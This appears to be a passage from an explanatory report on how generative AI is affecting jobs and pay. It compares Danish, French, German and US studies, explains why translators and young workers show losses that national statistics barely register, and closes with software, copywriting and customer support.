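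Other data show a similar pattern with smaller or less certain effects. A Census Bureau working paper, as reported by Silicon Canals, found that early-career employment was 12% lower in the most exposed combinations of industry and state ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that firms in France had cut permanent hiring of young people most in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively was no different from that at other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations and stable employment overall.

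The number of jobs in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment, because young people can take other jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. The result did not change when they added graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. A graduate who planned to write marketing copy but works in a shop counts as employed in all of these measures.

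### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

If AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people, the decline should be steepest at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalists, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers, but not translators. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours, so the economists could compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after November 2022.

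Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

Early-career workers did lose ground in Denmark. Their share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of about 8%. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which were 43% of the total, and the estimates rule out an effect there larger than about a third of a point:

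0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

Employers' adoption of AI could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the rest may come from the wider economy, or from firms that froze hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

Comparing employers that use AI with employers that do not measures the effect of the employer's decision, but in translation and homework help, the customer often made that decision. Suppose one translation agency uses chatbots and another does not, and both lose a tenth of their orders to clients who have started using ChatGPT themselves. Comparing the two agencies would show no effect, though AI caused the whole loss.

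Humlum and Vestergaard also looked for effects of AI on firms that don't use it. The 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%, which makes a large hidden loss unlikely. But the study's records end in December 2024, before AI agents could take on multi-step tasks, so a study of the same workplaces today could produce different results.

### Conflicting evidence on pay

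AI could also affect wages before it affects employment. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, using US household survey data up to August 2025. They used a version of difference-in-differences that compares each exposed occupation with a weighted blend of less exposed occupations whose earnings or unemployment followed a similar path before ChatGPT. Weekly earnings in the exposed occupations rose by $89 (in 2010 prices) relative to these controls, and unemployment barely changed. Ordinary difference-in-differences showed a 1.2-point rise in unemployment, but that figure is unreliable because the exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT.

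A change in the survey may explain part of the $89. Until April 2024, the survey recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that. Since then, it has recorded top earners at the average for the highest-paid 3%. If a tenth of an occupation's workers were at the old cap and are now recorded at $4,000, the occupation's average rises by about $112 without anyone getting a raise. Exposed occupations pay more, so they have more people at the cap, and their earnings grew faster than other occupations' earnings mainly in 2024 and 2025.

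Edlich and Slok (2026) found the opposite in a second American study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo. They also measured exposure by what people do with Claude. They estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in high-exposure occupations after 2023, mostly among the lowest earners, and no effect on employment.

| Study | Data | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
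| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | 19% gap at ages 22 to 25, none for experienced workers | Little difference in base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and pay records to December 2024 | No difference at workplaces that encourage chatbots | No effect above 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | US household survey to August 2025 | Unemployment unchanged | Up $89 a week |
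| Edlich and Slok | 321 US occupations, 2015 to 2025 | No effect detected | Slower real growth |

The studies found that total employment in exposed occupations has not collapsed. Their results differ on whether AI raised or lowered pay, so neither wage result is a good basis for a forecast.

### Why platforms show large losses and national data show little

Translators' platform earnings can fall by 15% to 30% while national figures hardly move, partly because the occupation is small. If all 73,900 American interpreter and translator jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by about 0.05%. Most of Chegg's experts were in India, so American statistics never included them.

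Even the loss among young workers is small when spread over the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The gap between an 11% fall and a 10% rise is 21% of those jobs:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

The missing jobs therefore amount to at most about 1.2% of the jobs in the sample, and ordinary growth elsewhere easily hides them.

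Employment data also miss many people who lost work. The ADP study covers only full-time employees, the Danish pay records cover only employees, and household surveys count a freelance translator as employed if she did as little as one hour of paid work that week. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said they had been promoted because of it. A freelancer who has lost half her orders could truthfully say she had not lost a job. The 3% is only about 38 respondents, although the same share of all American employees would be more than 4.5 million people.

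Employers have been slower than freelancers' clients to turn AI into savings. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought a company version and trained their staff, 93% of workers had tried one, but only 28% used one daily and 19% saved more than an hour a day. If ten employees each save half an hour of a 7.5-hour day, the team saves five hours, or two thirds of one person's work, which is too little to cut a full position. Among Danish users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. A client who orders translations one at a time can save money on each job that AI does instead.

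Employers can also keep a job but remove its exposed tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) studied this in 9.4 million American job ads from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each ad and judged whether AI could greatly shorten them, which gave each ad an exposure score. The average score fell during 2023 and later partly recovered.

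The average exposure of job ads can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they redesign those jobs. Suppose half of all ads are for writers, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with 0.2, so the average is 0.50. If employers cut writers to 40% of ads, the average falls to 0.44. If they also rewrite the writers' ads to include more interviewing and less drafting, lowering their exposure to 0.7, the average falls to 0.40. In the real data, shifts in hiring accounted for 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onward, redesigned jobs for 39.5%, and the combination of the two for the rest. Job ads measure these changes only approximately, because employers may change the wording without changing the work, and the technology industry's hiring boom ended over the same period.

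Job redesign can protect employees, but freelancers cannot count on it. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates two effects of a firm adopting AI: the whole firm becomes more productive, and the tasks left for each type of worker change. An employee who loses one task may benefit from the firm's growth and take on another, whereas a freelance translator whose client saves money on translation has no other role at that client.

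Some employees have also moved to better jobs. By December 2024, Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most clearly into IT support. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings, though people who change occupation are often ambitious and might have done well anyway.

### Software, copywriting and customer support

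Software development is a useful comparison because people do it both as freelancers and as employees. Like translation, it produces text and needs no physical presence. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, freelance job posts for software and web development fell by about a fifth. Among ADP's clients, total employment in the most exposed group of occupations, which includes software developers, grew over three and a half years, and the losses were among young workers. The two sources differ in period and method, but the contrast suggests that the freelance contract explains a good part of what happened to translators.

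The gap for young workers in the payroll data hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so the result is not limited to software. It is also unclear whether young developers lost jobs because their own employers adopted AI. In Denmark, early-career jobs in software development, customer support, law and marketing all declined, but no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

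Software developers' work is changing much as translators' did. Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers no longer write code and only review what AI produces. Translators who moved to post-editing usually took a lower rate, but there is no sign so far of a similar cut in developers' pay. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose slightly faster for American developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the gap has since narrowed. This may only reflect firms hiring fewer of the lowest-paid beginners. Developers also have protections that translators of business documents lack. A program that crashes is harder to overlook than an awkward sentence, and a company that gets software more cheaply may order much more of it and need people to maintain it.

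Copywriting, which clients often buy by the piece, has followed translation more closely. Business writers on the platform that Qiao and colleagues studied had similar losses. Writers and authors are fifth in Microsoft's ranking, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

Customer support is probably the best test still to come, because it resembles translation in most respects and employs far more people. Much of the work is text, customers tolerate imperfect answers, and companies often outsource it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the exposure of customer service work rises from about 50% with early language models to more than 80% with models that can reason and handle images and sound. Employment of young support workers in the United States has fallen, but the cause of any particular cut is hard to establish. When the clothing company H&M announced in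 February 2026 that it would lay off 181 people at a customer service center in Chicago, it did not mention AI. If a company ends its contract with an outside call center, the job losses may show up only in the country where the call center operates.
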